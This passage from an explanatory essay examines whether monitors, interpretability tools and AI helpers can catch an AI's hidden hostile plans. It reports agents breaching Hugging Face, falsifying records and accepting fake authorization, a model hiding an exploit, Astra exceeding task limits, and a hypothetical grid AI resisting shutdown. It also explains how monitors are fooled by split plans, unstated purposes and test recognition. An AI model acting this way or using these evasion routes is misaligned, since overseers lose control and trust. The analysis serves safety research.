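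They expect that anything a model has to think about for many steps in a row will still appear in the text. Devising the grid plan would be like that, but carrying it out might not be. Once the AI has the plan, each step may need only a slight preference for one reasonable option over another, such as ending the drills over paying for them. A monitor would have its best chance while the AI was first working the plan out, which could be long before anything changed at the substations. (An AI that started each job with a blank memory would have to work the plan out again or leave itself notes, and either would give the monitor another chance.)

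### Looking inside the model

Developers who don't trust a model's written reasoning can try to read the calculations behind it. At each layer, a model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns them into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how researchers make two modified copies of the model. One receives the activations and writes a description of them. The other uses only that description to reconstruct the original numbers. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the model's state.

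The tool has produced striking evidence that people can read a model's unstated intentions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers who used it while training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work, though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading. In another audit, a model had exploited a weakness and then cleaned up after itself. The tool described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless. A similar description of the security update would help the engineer at the utility.

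But the descriptions may not always reveal what the model was thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that publicly released versions of the tool largely summarise the text the model has just read, and often make up quotations from it. This may be partly because the copy that writes the descriptions is first trained on summaries of that text. If a transcript shows a model breaking in and deleting the evidence, a good summary would mention concealment whether or not the tool had detected an intention. The case of the grader is harder to explain this way, because the text contained nothing about grading for the tool to summarise.

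Researchers can test such tools fairly by training a hidden behavior into a model and checking whether investigators find it. *AuditBench* (February 2026) did this with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. AI investigators examined them with 13 sets of tools. The most successful investigators used tools that only put questions to a model and studied its answers, without looking inside it. Newer tools may do better. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

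Audits like these could make the engineer's job much easier. If an auditor discovered before installation that the AI wanted to make itself impossible to switch off, the auditor would not have to recognize a plan, because none would have begun.

### More than a day's warning?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down most of what a monitor would have needed. One wrote that their actions were "arguably unauthorized" but served the goal. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found that they had little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them.

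OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its current system would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an outside commentary, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught them.

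Still, OpenAI is describing how a monitor would have done on an incident its staff had already studied for weeks. While reviewing the old transcripts, they used what they had learned to make their monitor better at finding this type of behavior. If the system now in use includes those improvements, its builders improved it using knowledge of the same incident it is being judged on. A fairer test would leave the monitor unchanged and count how many later incidents discovered by other means it also catches.

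The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate. METR says the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to hack something. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, it would send the security team about 20 false alarms over 20,000 harmless runs. Küsters makes a similar objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, where he argues that being able to detect misbehavior in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. He concludes that such monitoring offers little practical protection. That seems too harsh for agents as open as these, but OpenAI would need to publish the number of false alarms to answer him.

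An early alert would not have told the team about Hugging Face either. A warning more than a day before the first break-in, early on 11 July, would have arrived before an agent found the working logins. The responders would have seen agents cheating and passing messages without permission. Their colleagues had seen much the same on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's estimate of the warning time may well be right, but the warning would probably have prevented the attack only if the company's new 30-minute rule had also been in force.

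Davies and Bearman add that such a monitor is an effective safeguard only while the model's reasoning stays readable. OpenAI published its claim on 26 August. Eight days later it released Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

### Reading the plan without recognizing it

Even honest and complete reasoning won't reveal a plan if no single transcript contains it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that took on assignments from the main coordinator often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' transcripts, METR found nine agents that had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. To work out what had happened, METR had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time is in the same position as the training office at the utility,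 which knows only about the drills. Many of these agents knew what the work was for, but a careful plotter could give each helper a task and a harmless reason for it.

A monitor may also accept a bad excuse. METR's AI analysts and one of Anthropic's monitors accepted excuses they found in transcripts. The agents also accepted excuses from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this "authorization" and went ahead. A monitor that checked only whether the agent had permission would have found apparent permission in the text.

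Sometimes an AI's reasoning does contain a plain admission. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated hacking tasks, and Financial Express reports that it carried out a full attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra often acknowledged the task's limits in its reasoning before going beyond them. A monitor could have caught those runs by comparing Astra's reasoning with its next actions.

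A strongly uncontainable plan is harder to detect this way, because the reader doesn't know the facts that make it dangerous. Suppose the utility's AI writes, "Choose the units whose clocks I can adjust over the network." Some of the equipment that protects power lines compares measurements taken at the same instant at both ends of a line, so someone who shifts one clock can make the equipment mistake a healthy line for a faulty one and switch it off. A protection engineer would know this, but a purchasing manager, or a monitor that hadn't been taught about power lines, could think the AI was only choosing convenient equipment. A superintelligent AI might rely on facts that no engineer has yet discovered.

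However, recognizing an intention takes far less knowledge than following a method. If the AI had added "so that I can black out the city if they try to stop me", the purchasing manager could have recognized the threat without knowing anything about clocks. Even a plan that relied on undiscovered physics would be easy to recognize as hostile if the AI stated its purpose. The danger is greatest when the AI writes down the method but not the purpose, and the thyroid experiment suggests that a model can leave out what influenced it without trying to.

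### Could trustworthy AI helpers keep people in the picture?

Someone who shares Deutsch's view could reasonably reply that people can have an AI read the transcripts for them, just as they use other tools to make up for limited speed and memory. If the monitoring AIs improve as fast as the AIs they watch, they can find a hostile plan and explain it, and people can understand the explanation.

METR's investigation is the best evidence for this reply. With AI analysts, three people made sense of the work of about 1,200 agents in six days. It also makes sense for AI helpers to find plans and for people to check them, because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. If a helper warns the engineer about the security update, it can list all ten steps, and she can confirm that the AI has taken the first six and that the rest would lock her out. She would still not be certain of the AI's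 motive, but she would know what to ask about before the update went live.

The reply depends on the helper being capable, independent and honest. METR's analysts made many mistakes even though they didn't have to finish before a plan was carried out. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, describing their work as "often missing key details, wrong". In Fortune's view, this casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely on AI monitors. The helper also shouldn't be a copy of the AI it is watching.

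The helper's honesty matters most when it reports nothing. The engineer can check a warning, but to confirm that there is no plan, she would have to do the whole search herself. If the helper reports nothing, there may be no plan, or the helper may have missed one or be protecting the plotter. She could read the helper's own reasoning, but that might be incomplete too.

She could also plant invented plots in the records and count how many the helper reports. This would expose a careless helper, but a dishonest one that could tell the planted plots from real ones might report every planted plot and keep quiet about a real one. Models sometimes recognize tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its results on how well Astra behaves.
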